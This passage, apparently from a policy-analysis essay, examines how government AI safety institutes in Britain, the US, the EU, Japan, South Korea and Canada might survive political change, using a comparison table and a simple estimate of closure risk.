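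A patron can lose interest, so the institute would be safer with organised users. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest helping Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that test and certify AI systems. The industry supports 12,500 jobs and adds over £1 billion a year to the economy. The institute could help set requirements for government contracts, and the national accreditation body could certify firms that met them. Those firms would have a reason to defend the institute. They might also press it to require more of the services they sell. Wilson warned about this kind of capture, by groups other than the regulated industry.

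### Institutes elsewhere

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries. The table covers three of them and the EU's AI Office, which, unlike the others, enforces a law. The last column describes their position at the start of 2026.

| Body | Legal basis | Powers | Change of government since founding | State in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission decision of 2024, with powers from the AI Act | Can demand information and evaluate general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine their developers | New Commission in December 2024, same president | Supervising developers, with fines available from August 2026 |
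| Japan | Government decision, inside an existing public agency | None over releases | Two new prime ministers, same leading party | Testing and writing guidance |
| South Korea | Opened in a state research institute, later covered by the AI Basic Act | None over releases | Opposition won the presidency in June 2025 | Operating, with its statute newly in force |
| Canada | Government decision | None over releases | New prime minister in March 2025, same party | Funding and conducting research |

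South Korea is the most useful comparison. Its legislature passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, before the presidency changed hands, and the institute survived the change, as Lewis's figures on statutes would lead us to expect. But both main parties supported the Act, and their agreement may have protected the institute more than the law itself did.

The EU AI Office is closer to entrepreneurial politics, because it can impose costs on a few large companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, after complaints from industry and some governments. The same proposal would have given the AI Office more enforcement work. An agency can therefore gain tasks while the rules it enforces are delayed, so an analyst should record the two changes separately.

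### What six young bodies can show

The American and British institutes were three years old in November 2026. If we count them up to December and the other four up to the start of the year, the six bodies had existed for about 12 agency-years without a closure. This record is compatible with very different risks of closure. If each body had a 10% chance of closing each year, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no closures (0.9¹²). At 20% a year, the chance would be 7%. The calculation assumes that the six bodies' risks are independent, although a single change in American policy could affect most of them.

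Comparing two countries can sometimes show that a supposed cause is not sufficient by itself. For example, bipartisan support in Congress did not bring the US institute a larger budget. The comparison cannot show which of the other possible causes mattered, because Britain and the United States differ on nearly all of them. Adding Japan, South Korea and Canada helps only a little, since each also has its own constitution, budget and developers.

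Changes within one country are easier to interpret because most other conditions stay the same. When the institute lost access for 17 days, its staff, money and legal status did not change, so the American request is the obvious explanation. Britain's G20 presidency will end in late 2027, and a general election is due by August 2029. A budget cut soon after the presidency would suggest that the institute had depended on its usefulness in diplomacy. If the institute kept its money and testers under a government that disliked it, the explanation based on friendly prime ministers would look much weaker.
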